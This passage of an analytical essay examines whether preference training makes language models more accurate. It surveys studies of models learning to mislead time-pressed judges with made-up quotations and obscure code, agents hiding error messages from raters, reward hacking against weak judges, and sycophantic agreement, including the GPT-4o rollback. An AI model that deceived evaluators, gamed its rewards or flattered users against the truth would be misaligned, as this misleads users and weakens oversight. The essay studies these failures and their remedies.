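The bias might nevertheless help accuracy, in a way that resembles a third-factor explanation. Suppose a base policy gives 100 responses to one question. Of the 60 correct responses, 50 are direct and 10 are hedged, while of the 40 incorrect ones, 15 are direct and 25 are hedged. If raters who know nothing about the subject reward only directness, and training therefore multiplies the weight of direct responses by 4, the share of correct answers rises from 60% to 71%. Approval favours correct answers here even though no rater responded to their correctness, because what the model learned in pretraining explains both why it answered directly and why it answered correctly.

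I think this is a real but fragile third factor. It works only if the model hedges more when it is wrong, and training on approval creates an incentive to stop hedging altogether. In the example, the share of direct answers rises from 65% to 88%, so readers see fewer of the hedges that marked answers as doubtful.

Hosking and colleagues found that the connection can fail. They instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and compared crowdworkers' judgements with their own careful count of errors. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive outputs. They also thought that cautious outputs contained more errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers counted fewer, apparently because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. The tone came from an instruction rather than the model's uncertainty, so it was no guide to how much the model knew. Assertiveness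 still correlated at 0.68 with the crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality.

In the reward models that Fein and colleagues studied, the preference for confident wording also seems to be separable from the ability to recognise a better answer. They found a direction in each model's activations that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. The models became less biased against hedging, and their average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

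### Inconsistent raters

So far q has been a fixed number, but the same rater may give different verdicts on different days. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated identical or very similar material more than once in two public datasets. They counted a pair of ratings as inconsistent if the two differed by at least 15 points out of 100, which was true of 20% of the pairs in one dataset and 36% in the other. One person rated the same exchange of greetings between a user and the model at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

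In the second dataset, people rated how harmful various prompts were. Annotators with below-average inconsistency rated harm about 13 points higher than the others did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This is a large effect, but it concerns ratings of harm, not facts, so there is no answer key to show which majority was right. They also leave open whether removing these annotators would improve a reward model.

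Raters should judge factual answers more consistently than greetings, because they can look facts up. Someone who looks up the twentieth president on two different days should find the same name both times. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expect raters' choices to be stable when one response is clearly better. Developers can also identify careless raters by inserting questions with known answers, which is harder to do when raters are judging harm.

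Random inconsistency does less damage than one might expect. If a third of the raters' choices are reversed at random, a q of 80% becomes 60%. Raters still favour the correct answer more than half the time, so training at β = 5 raises accuracy from 60% to 92%, compared with 99.9% without the noise. On the questions where q was 45%, the noise brings it closer to one half, so accuracy falls to 52% instead of 35%. Random noise thus has much the same effect as lower optimization pressure. Aouad and colleagues ran a more realistic version of this test, in which noise reversed 33.6% of the gold model's choices, most often when the two responses were close in quality. The peak reward still grew slowly with more data.

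Errors that many raters share are more serious, because collecting more ratings doesn't cancel them out. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful working conditions could be one source of such errors, and propose tests that they have not yet carried out. On easy factual questions, raters too tired to open the list of presidents would choose whichever answer looks better. If a whole team works under the same conditions, the share who check may fall below the level that keeps q above one half.

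## Hard technical questions that raters cannot readily check

A rater judging a program has no reference list to consult and must read the code, think of inputs that might break it and run it, usually within a few minutes. A 2024 experiment suggested that preference training under these conditions makes answers more convincing but not more correct. A 2026 re-examination found serious faults in part of that experiment. The faults are useful evidence because they show what happens when a reward model lacks the information that would settle a question.

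### More approval without more correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge model outputs on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. Correctness in both tasks was independent of the judges. Three to five people with no time limit had settled the answer to each question, and a correct program had to pass a full suite of unit tests, 34 on average.

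Thirty-five experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or students, judged the answers to the passage questions. They could see the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could write and run their own tests. Judges earned more for accurate judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

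The researchers trained the models with three rewards. For the passage questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to such questions and the other on the general preferences of users on a website that compares chatbots. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they designed the third reward to imitate their judges. In a pilot, the students had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the suite.

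| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase there doesn't come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

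An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If half the model's answers were correct, the judges would have approved wrong answers more often than correct ones, so their approval would be slight evidence that an answer was wrong. This looks like the evidence of probable error that Vavova asks a debunker to provide.

Carelessness doesn't explain the result. The judges used their full three minutes on the passages both before and after the model was trained. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

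Their comments suggest a better explanation. Before training, the model's mistakes were often easy to spot, for instance because an argument began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were consistent and included invented quotations or statistics that the judges believed. Its wrong programs also became harder to read. One passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full suite. The untrained model's program for the same problem had passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the error easy to find. A muddled argument is a useful warning of a mistake, much like a hedge, and training removed many of these warnings without removing the mistakes.

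Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which a model earned reward only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. On a subset of 160 questions, correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that judges approved rose much less than it had with the other rewards. The larger increase with the other rewards therefore depended on what was rewarded, not just on the use of reinforcement learning. The control also shows that judges can fail to approve correct answers. Because the model was not rewarded for arguing well about the passages, its arguments were generally unconvincing, and judges often said they were unsure.

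### What the reward model could see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on these experiments and found problems in the code. The reward models for the passage questions were given only the question, the two options and the argument they were scoring, without the passage. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the main text does not discuss the missing passage.

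During training, the language model saw only the beginning of each story, because the code cut the text off after about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it judged that about 86% to 88% did not. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of the questions.

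If someone had rewritten one of these stories to make the other answer correct, the reward model would have given every argument the same score. Superfluity, the debunker's claim that truth adds nothing to the explanation, is therefore true of these rewards. In the two-answer model, q would be close to one half on average, and training would favour arguments that sounded good without changing accuracy, which is roughly what happened.

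If the control used the same shortened stories, the model learned to answer more questions correctly even though it usually didn't receive the relevant part of the story. It may have used clues in the wording of the options, or relied on the minority of stories whose openings were enough to answer the question.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both models the full stories. This required a newer language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in much longer texts than the original Llama-2-7B. They also had the model reason before answering instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. In the two-answer model, a rise from 49% to 72% requires the reward to favour the correct answer 73% of the time at β = 1, but only 55% of the time at β = 5.

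In a further test, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the information again, and accuracy stayed near chance. This is the most useful comparison in the dispute because the two runs differed mainly in whether the models could see the evidence.

This result does not support everything Chandna and colleagues conclude. They attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing information. But the pattern did not return when they withheld the information again, so the new model or the new prompts must have contributed, and they did not test these separately. Accuracy had also originally fallen by only about two points. The new prompts told the reward model to judge whether the answer was correct and to distrust quotations that a program had not found in the story. Those instructions were not enough on their own, but they may have helped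 the reward model use the story when it was provided. A reward model that had only learned general preferences might have gained less.

The re-examination also covers only one of the three rewards and includes no human judges. A model that is right 72% of the time still gives wrong answers, and nobody has measured how convincing they are. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code had cut off about a third of the problem statements and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They did not retrain the programming model, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

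The original authors replied that they had deliberately kept the article from the reward model to represent a realistic rater, since people with little time cannot check a long article against every answer. They added that popular training software often truncates inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They also said they had never instructed a model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

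The last point is fair, but the first is unconvincing. A rater with three minutes can still search the passage for a name or check whether a quotation appears in it. In the earlier work the paper cites as a precedent, the judges also lacked the full story, but they had a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. If raters have no access to the passage, the model can invent evidence without risk of being caught, and inventing evidence is one of the things it learned to do.

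This criticism does not undermine the human results. Hurried people who had the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers when the arguments were better. But the passage experiments do not show what ordinary preference training does, because a developer would normally give a reward model the text that a question is about.

The two papers support the account of evidence that a defender of preference-trained models would give. Approval followed correctness when the judge, whether a person or a reward model, had the evidence that settles the question and could use it. This is a tracking account, since a different story would have led to different rewards. A debunker would therefore look for questions on which raters lack that evidence, as a reward model does without the story.

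### Whether expert work hides the evidence

Raters of some expert work cannot see everything they need to judge it. A model may summarise a long report that the rater never opens, or carry out a task on a computer and report that it succeeded. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works through simple cases of this kind, including one in which an agent types commands into a user's terminal while the rater sees only a log of the output. If the agent can hide its error messages, training may favour hiding them, because the rater then overestimates how well the work went.

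Making raters more suspicious would not solve this problem. If they treat a log with few messages as a sign of failure, training can favour an agent that adds detail they would rather not read, just to prove that it succeeded. The agent's work is then honest but worse than it could have been.

In programming and mathematics, by contrast, raters usually have the information they need. The problem and the program together determine whether the program is correct. The students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had both but only ten minutes to judge, and they approved 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. Their expert verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with one another and 0.59 with the crude two-test reward, but only 0.49 with correctness.

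Developers can pay raters to spend longer on each question. The people who gave the correct answers to the passage questions had no time limit, and that was largely what separated them from the judges, who had three minutes. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, notes that expert judgements are expensive to obtain. If a careful judgement takes 15 minutes instead of three, the same budget buys a fifth as many.

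Collecting fewer comparisons and giving raters more time for each may be worthwhile. If peak reward grows with the number of comparisons as slowly as Aouad and colleagues found, going from 300,000 comparisons to 60,000 lowers it by only about 7%. Collecting more hurried judgements, however many, will not help on a question where hurried raters prefer the wrong answer.

More time wouldn't help raters with a third group of questions, because nobody can yet know the answers. Examples are whether a proposed experiment will work and how patients will fare ten years after a new treatment. The survey adds that open-ended tasks may have several valid answers, depending on the context. Raters can follow current expert opinion on such questions, but if the experts share a mistake, training will reward it. A third-factor reply would have to explain why expert opinion tends to be right in that field,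 and that explanation would have little to do with language models.

### Help for raters

One reply to the debunker is that raters can get help from other models. A bug is often hard to find but easy to confirm. Someone checking the program that sorts photographs may never think to try two photographs with the same date. If another model suggests it, the rater can run the test in seconds and see that a photograph has disappeared. The rater then only has to judge whether the program fails on this input, which is easier than judging whether it has any fault.

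*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which model-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics also reported problems that did not exist. In the paper's own experiment, a stronger model solves a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defends its solution to a judge, which is a weaker language model. A critic then says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The judge sees the whole problem and solution, so the experiment tests whether debate helps it check a solution, not whether debate reveals hidden evidence.

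They compared this arrangement with one in which the stronger model defended its solution and nobody criticised it. Their score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions:

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic puzzles | +15.7 points |
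| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance, and the first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. Endorsing wrong solutions is the most important error to avoid in preference training, because it teaches the model to produce more of them. The judge doesn't have to be very capable. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for the model it was judging.

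The successful pairs were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judges checked much less once a critic was involved and treated its opinion as testimony. Because they studied only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis. They also found that further rounds of argument added almost nothing to the critic's first statement.

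The second condition matters for the debunking argument as well as for accuracy. A judge who runs a suggested test is responding to how the program behaves, but one who trusts the critic without running the test approves whatever the critic approves, so the debunker can ask what the critic's training rewarded.

Human judges have so far benefited less clearly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They chose participants so that about half began with a mistaken view of the topic. In the main condition, participants picked one of two statements, read a short debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite sides, and picked again. Their accuracy rose from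 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for an assigned answer and participants could question it, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In the two-answer model, raising q from 41% to 58% would make training improve a model's accuracy instead of reducing it. But only about 90 people took part in the main condition, so 57.6% is not clearly above 50%. Pooling several people's votes and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

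Developers could also discard verdicts that raters are unsure about. Among people who had read a debate, 61.3% of all verdicts were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. This might not still work after training. When Wen and colleagues tested answers to questions about the passages, preference training increased the number of wrong answers that judges endorsed with complete confidence.

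The comparison with a single adviser is also less favourable to debate than it looks. The researchers in that experiment assigned the adviser an answer to defend, and half of the assigned answers were wrong. A developer would more naturally use a model that argues for the answer it rates most likely. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two experiments with people who consulted a model under more natural conditions, and neither found an overall advantage for the groups that received extra help. Its authors knew of no published test in which human judges using a more elaborate method had done better than people who consulted a modern model arguing for its own answer. The result from Carro and colleagues does not provide one.

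Replacing human judges with AI judges gives inconsistent results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that models imitating people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

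Most of these experiments measure how well a judge assesses a fixed set of answers. Training is a harder test, because the model adapts to the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studied this on mathematics problems with verifiable answers, using a weaker model as the judge. (RLAIF is preference training in which a model supplies the approval.) Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. With a critic, the judge stayed accurate throughout training and the model reached a higher peak accuracy. The paper reports that debate recovered 45% of the performance gap, so much of the loss from using a weak judge remained. It also warns that, without constraints, the critic may learn to exploit the judge as well.

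This evidence supports the rejoinder for questions where a critic can point to something the judge can check, such as an input that breaks a program. The support is much weaker for research proposals, where a good objection may be as hard to assess as the proposal itself.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The other reply is that raters need not judge hard questions. Developers could train a model on questions whose answers raters can check thoroughly, then rely on the general competence it acquires to answer the hard ones, as in the version of the defence closest to Parfit's.

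*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) summarises three encouraging early results. Peter Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy examples could do about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard examples. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues found that a reward model trained on easy problems could supervise training on harder ones. Collin Burns and colleagues showed that a weak model's labels could bring out abilities in a stronger model that the weak model lacked.

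Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested the idea more finely and got less encouraging results. They measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question, using a formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = σ(ability − difficulty)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula applied to a model and a question instead of two answers. The researchers sorted the questions in each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes the trained model did worse than it had with no extra training.

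These results bear only indirectly on raters. Kordi and colleagues trained models on correct answers rather than on answers that raters approved, and they counted questions as hard when models got them wrong, which may not be the questions people struggle to check. They found that difficulty for models has little to do with difficulty for people. For example, the number of reasoning steps in a solution had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one set of mathematics problems but −0.08 on another. So some questions that raters cannot check may be easy for a model, and its competence would then need to generalize only a little to cover them. Others may be far harder than anything in its training.

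The programming experiment is a more direct warning, although its truncated prompts make it weaker evidence than it first appeared. Training rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in a suite, and the model learned to satisfy simple checks on new problems. Wrong programs began to pass the students' own tests, which had played no part in training, but programs were hardly more likely to pass the full suite.

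A defender can reply that this wasn't training on easy questions. The problems were hard and the check was incomplete, so a wrong program could earn the full reward. If raters check easy problems completely, only correct programs earn it. This difference gives developers a good reason to keep questions out of preference training when the raters' checks are poor. But a method that is correct on every easy problem could still be wrong on hard ones.

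*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers this strategy for tasks such as planning research, which have no clear criterion of success. If performance on easier tasks reliably predicted performance on these, nobody would need to judge the harder ones. The paper doubts that success on verifiable tasks explains much of what models can already do on tasks without clear criteria. It suggests that models learned those abilities from feedback on similar tasks, and it regards human feedback as unreliable when tasks are hard to supervise. If so, the apparent success of easy-to-hard generalization may partly result from approval on hard questions, which the strategy was supposed to avoid relying on.

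When experts can establish the answers to hard questions at some expense, developers can test a sample. They could have specialists grade, with no time limit, 200 randomly chosen hard answers from before the training and another 200 from after it. Each sample would give the share of correct answers to within about seven points, which would have been enough to detect the rise from 49% to 72%. This test wouldn't work for proposals that nobody has tried yet, because the specialists could only say whether they approve of them.

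## Answers that flatter or agree with the user

Giving raters more time or better tools won't help if they have the evidence and still prefer the wrong answer. Suppose a user writes that Hayes was the twentieth president and asks what he did in office. One reply corrects this to Garfield. Another describes Hayes's presidency and compliments the user's interest in history. A rater with the list of presidents open may still choose the second reply because it is friendlier, or because it answers the question the user asked. A rater who is also the user may choose it because they think it is right.

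Sycophancy is endorsing a user's stated or implied belief when it is false. A model that habitually agrees can therefore look accurate as long as its users are right. Sycophancy is one of the strongest cases for a debunker, because the user's opinion would explain raters' approval whatever the facts were. But how often raters prefer agreement to correction, and how training on that preference affects the model, are empirical questions.

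### What raters rewarded in the early data

The best-known early evidence comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained partly on human feedback. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also repeated users' mistakes about who wrote famous poems, although they could name the right poet when asked directly.

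To find out whether human preferences were responsible, Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from hh-rlhf, a public set of Anthropic's preference data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature contributed to people's choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

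Each φ is 1 if response a has more of the feature, −1 if response b does, and 0 if they are equal. The weights, α, measure how much the features matter. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the difference between the two scores split into named parts. The weight on matching the user's beliefs therefore describes people's choices between responses that GPT-4 labeled equally truthful.

In such choices, people tended to prefer the response that matched the user's beliefs, and this match was consistently one of the best predictors of which response they chose. But when two responses matched the user's beliefs equally well, people tended to prefer the more truthful one. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

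These effects are small, but they don't show whether training would make a model more or less accurate. If being true and being welcome are each worth at most six points, the regression implies that people choose an unwelcome truth over an otherwise similar welcome falsehood between 44% and 56% of the time. In the two-answer model, training at β = 5 would then move a language model that starts at 60% accuracy to between 31% and 83%. GPT-4 had to judge the truth of each response for itself, and errors in its labels may have made truthfulness look less important than it was.

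Sharma and colleagues tested this kind of competition using 266 common misconceptions. A user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 then scored three replies: one that agreed persuasively, one that only said the user was wrong, and one that explained why. It scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher 45% of the time.

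The 95% figure partly reflects how the researchers produced the replies. They chose each agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model, while the bare corrections gave no details. The contrast between the two corrections is more informative because it suggests that a reply can win approval for an unwelcome truth by explaining it well.

Crowdworkers who compared the agreeing replies with the explained corrections also usually preferred the corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. They were not the users who held the misconceptions, and they could not look anything up, so their mistakes are better evidence of how hard the misconceptions were to judge than of how much flattery influences people.

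Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-N selection made an earlier model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about a poem. But during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. It was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so raters' approval can't have been the only source of its sycophancy.

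### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out what determines the direction. Let g be 1 if a reply endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. For any prompt and any optimization pressure β,

average of g after training − average of g before training = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

The covariance is taken over replies from the base policy, and Z is still the normalizing constant, the base policy's average of e^(βr). The formula holds because training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr)/Z, so the new average of g is the base policy's average of g · e^(βr), divided by Z. Subtracting the old average of g leaves a fraction with Z as its denominator. Its numerator is the average of g · e^(βr) minus the product of the averages of g and e^(βr), which is their covariance.

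The theorem holds for any bounded measure of behaviour, including length or politeness. For sycophancy, it implies that agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies have larger values of e^(βr), on average, than correcting ones. If p is the base policy's probability of agreeing, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting replies, the change is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

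Suppose the base policy agrees with the user about Hayes 30% of the time, and each agreeing reply gets a reward of 1 while each correction gets 0. At β = 1, m₁ is 2.72 and m₀ is 1, so training raises the rate of agreement from 30% to 54%. Best-of-N selection follows a similar rule, with a power of each reply's reward percentile in place of the exponential.

Under weak pressure, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is approximately

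β · p(1 − p) · (average reward of agreeing replies − average reward of correcting replies)

Shapira and colleagues call the difference in the last bracket the mean reward gap. At β = 0.1, both formulas give a rise of 2.1 points in the example. So when the pressure is weak, a developer only needs to know which kind of reply scores higher on average.

Strong pressure can make a model less sycophantic, through the same kind of reversal as in the earlier example where a few incorrect responses had very high rewards. Suppose that 2% of the corrections are unusually tactful and clear and have a reward of 3, while the others still have a reward of 0. Agreement still has the higher average reward, and its share of responses rises from 30% to 46% at β = 1. But its share falls to 26% at β = 2 and 5% at β = 3, because the few excellent corrections become much more likely. Raters' opinion of the best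 correction a model can write may therefore matter more than their opinion of its typical correction.

The factor p(1 − p) explains why a confident base policy barely changes in training. If the model agrees with the user only 1% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0, training at β = 1 raises the rate to just 2.7%. Shapira and colleagues say that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but that depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward, since at β = 5 the rate would reach 60%. The model must also be confident after hearing what the user thinks. The assistants that misattributed poems could name the right poet when nobody had suggested a wrong one, but they still repeated the user's mistake.

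The theorem takes the reward as given, so Shapira and colleagues also ask what choices by raters would produce a reward gap. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits those choices exactly, the mean reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one. This average can be negative even when raters choose agreement more than half the time. Suppose 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so weak training would make agreement slightly less common. If the formula fits badly, the gap can have the opposite sign from the average log-odds.

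The mathematics also suggests a remedy. Developers could subtract a penalty from the reward of every reply that endorses a false belief, and

(1/β) · ln(m₁ / m₀)

is the smallest penalty that stops training from making such replies more common. In the original example it is 1 point at β = 1, which would keep the rate of agreement at 30%. The penalty prevents an increase without removing the sycophancy already in the base policy. It also requires a way of detecting agreement and of knowing which beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this version, although they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a penalty on agreement made sycophantic replies less common.

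### How often reward models favour agreement

To see how common such reward gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from two general-knowledge collections and one collection of algebra problems, and wrote prompts in which a user either suggests an answer or challenges the model's first reply. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says the answer is probably yes. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the replies.

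The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer and was similar for all three reward models.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to replies from a different language model. As N increased, sycophancy became more common on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less common on the others. Over all the prompts, that model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

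On a substantial minority of prompts, the reward favoured false replies, and stronger selection made those replies more common. This is evidence that error is probable on those prompts, so the debunker can claim more than a possible divergence between approval and truth. A developer can identify the affected prompts in advance by measuring that divergence.

The defender can point out that on most prompts where a user had just expressed a false belief, the reward was higher for replies that corrected it. On those prompts, stronger selection made the replies more accurate. Preference optimization therefore has no built-in tendency towards flattery, and its effect depends on which replies it rewards on each prompt.

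Both claims need qualifying because the researchers instructed the model how to answer in all 128 replies. For half of them, they told the model to support the user's view and not to admit that it could be wrong. For the other half, they told it to put accuracy first and correct the user. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gap could reflect style, since an instruction to support somebody may also make a reply warmer or more assertive. The even split also doesn't show how often a model would agree without being told to. The second test partly addresses this concern because its replies came from a model that had received neither instruction.

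A reward model may also score a false reply highly because it fails to detect the error, not because the reply agrees with the user. If it scores "muscle turns into fat" highly even when the user has expressed no opinion, the problem is the same one that raters face on hard questions. Scoring the same replies after a neutral version of the question would separate the two explanations. Some of the prompts are also poorly suited to the test. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is no false belief to correct.

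Where the user's opinion does explain the reward, the debunker's Superfluity premise is true. The reward would have favoured Garfield if the user had named Garfield. A defender might correctly answer that users are often right, so a model that agrees with them will often be right too. Its agreement tracks the truth to the extent that the users do, but it gives the user no new evidence. If a model agrees with everything, a user who was 70% confident before asking should still be 70% confident afterwards.

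Most models fall in between. Suppose a model endorses 95% of users' true beliefs and 30% of their false ones. Its agreement should raise a user's confidence in a belief from 70% to 88%. If training makes the model endorse 54% of false beliefs, as in the example about Hayes, its agreement should raise that confidence only to 80%. Its disagreement is still strong evidence and should lower the user's confidence from 70% to about 20%. The assistant in the simulated shop showed the same asymmetry, since its unwelcome answers remained reliable after training.

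### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

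OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift.

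A modest change in the weights given to different training signals can reverse which reply training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a correction 1 point above a flattering reply, while user ratings score the flattering reply 1.5 points above the correction. If the main signal has 70% of the weight and user ratings have 30%, the correction wins by 0.25 points. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply wins by the same amount.

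OpenAI's checks before the release didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Users' approval had helped to shape the model, and users then approved of the result. This resembles the patient who answers doubts about their colour vision by looking at the wall again. The expert testers' impressions were vaguer but came from a more independent source. User feedback was still useful as one of the signals that OpenAI monitored over the following weekend, when it concluded that the model was misbehaving.

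The episode supports the debunker's view of one reward signal more than it supports a general argument against preference training. The earlier version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI restored, had also learned from reward signals, and OpenAI considered its replies more balanced. The company reported no change in factual accuracy. The faults it described included validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions, and many such replies contain no factual claim to check. Because OpenAI had changed several things at once, we can't tell from its account how much of the shift the ratings caused.

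### Users and independent annotators

People who give ChatGPT a thumbs-up are rating replies to their own messages, while annotators often judge replies to somebody else's. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might favour agreement. Agreement seems kind or supportive, which could influence anyone, and people favour replies that match their own beliefs. The second reason should matter most when the rater wrote the prompt and holds the mistaken belief expressed in it. They therefore conjecture, but have not tested, that training on users' ratings of replies to their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than training on independent annotators' ratings.

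The conjecture is plausible, but independent annotators aren't better raters in every respect. An annotator may share the user's misconception, and a user may know things an annotator doesn't, such as whether the bus the model recommended went to the airport. Users are at the greatest disadvantage when they immediately rate a reply about something they already believe.

Some indirect evidence comes from Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They examined three preference datasets in which people had different roles, including the hh-rlhf data that Sharma and colleagues had used. A language model graded how far each reply agreed with the user, and whether it had wrongly endorsed a claim that called for correction or qualification. The agreement gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply,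 minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

| Dataset | Who chose | Agreement gap | Only the preferred reply wrongly agreed | Only the other reply wrongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers taking the role of the user | +10.6 points | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | 10.9% | 8.8% |
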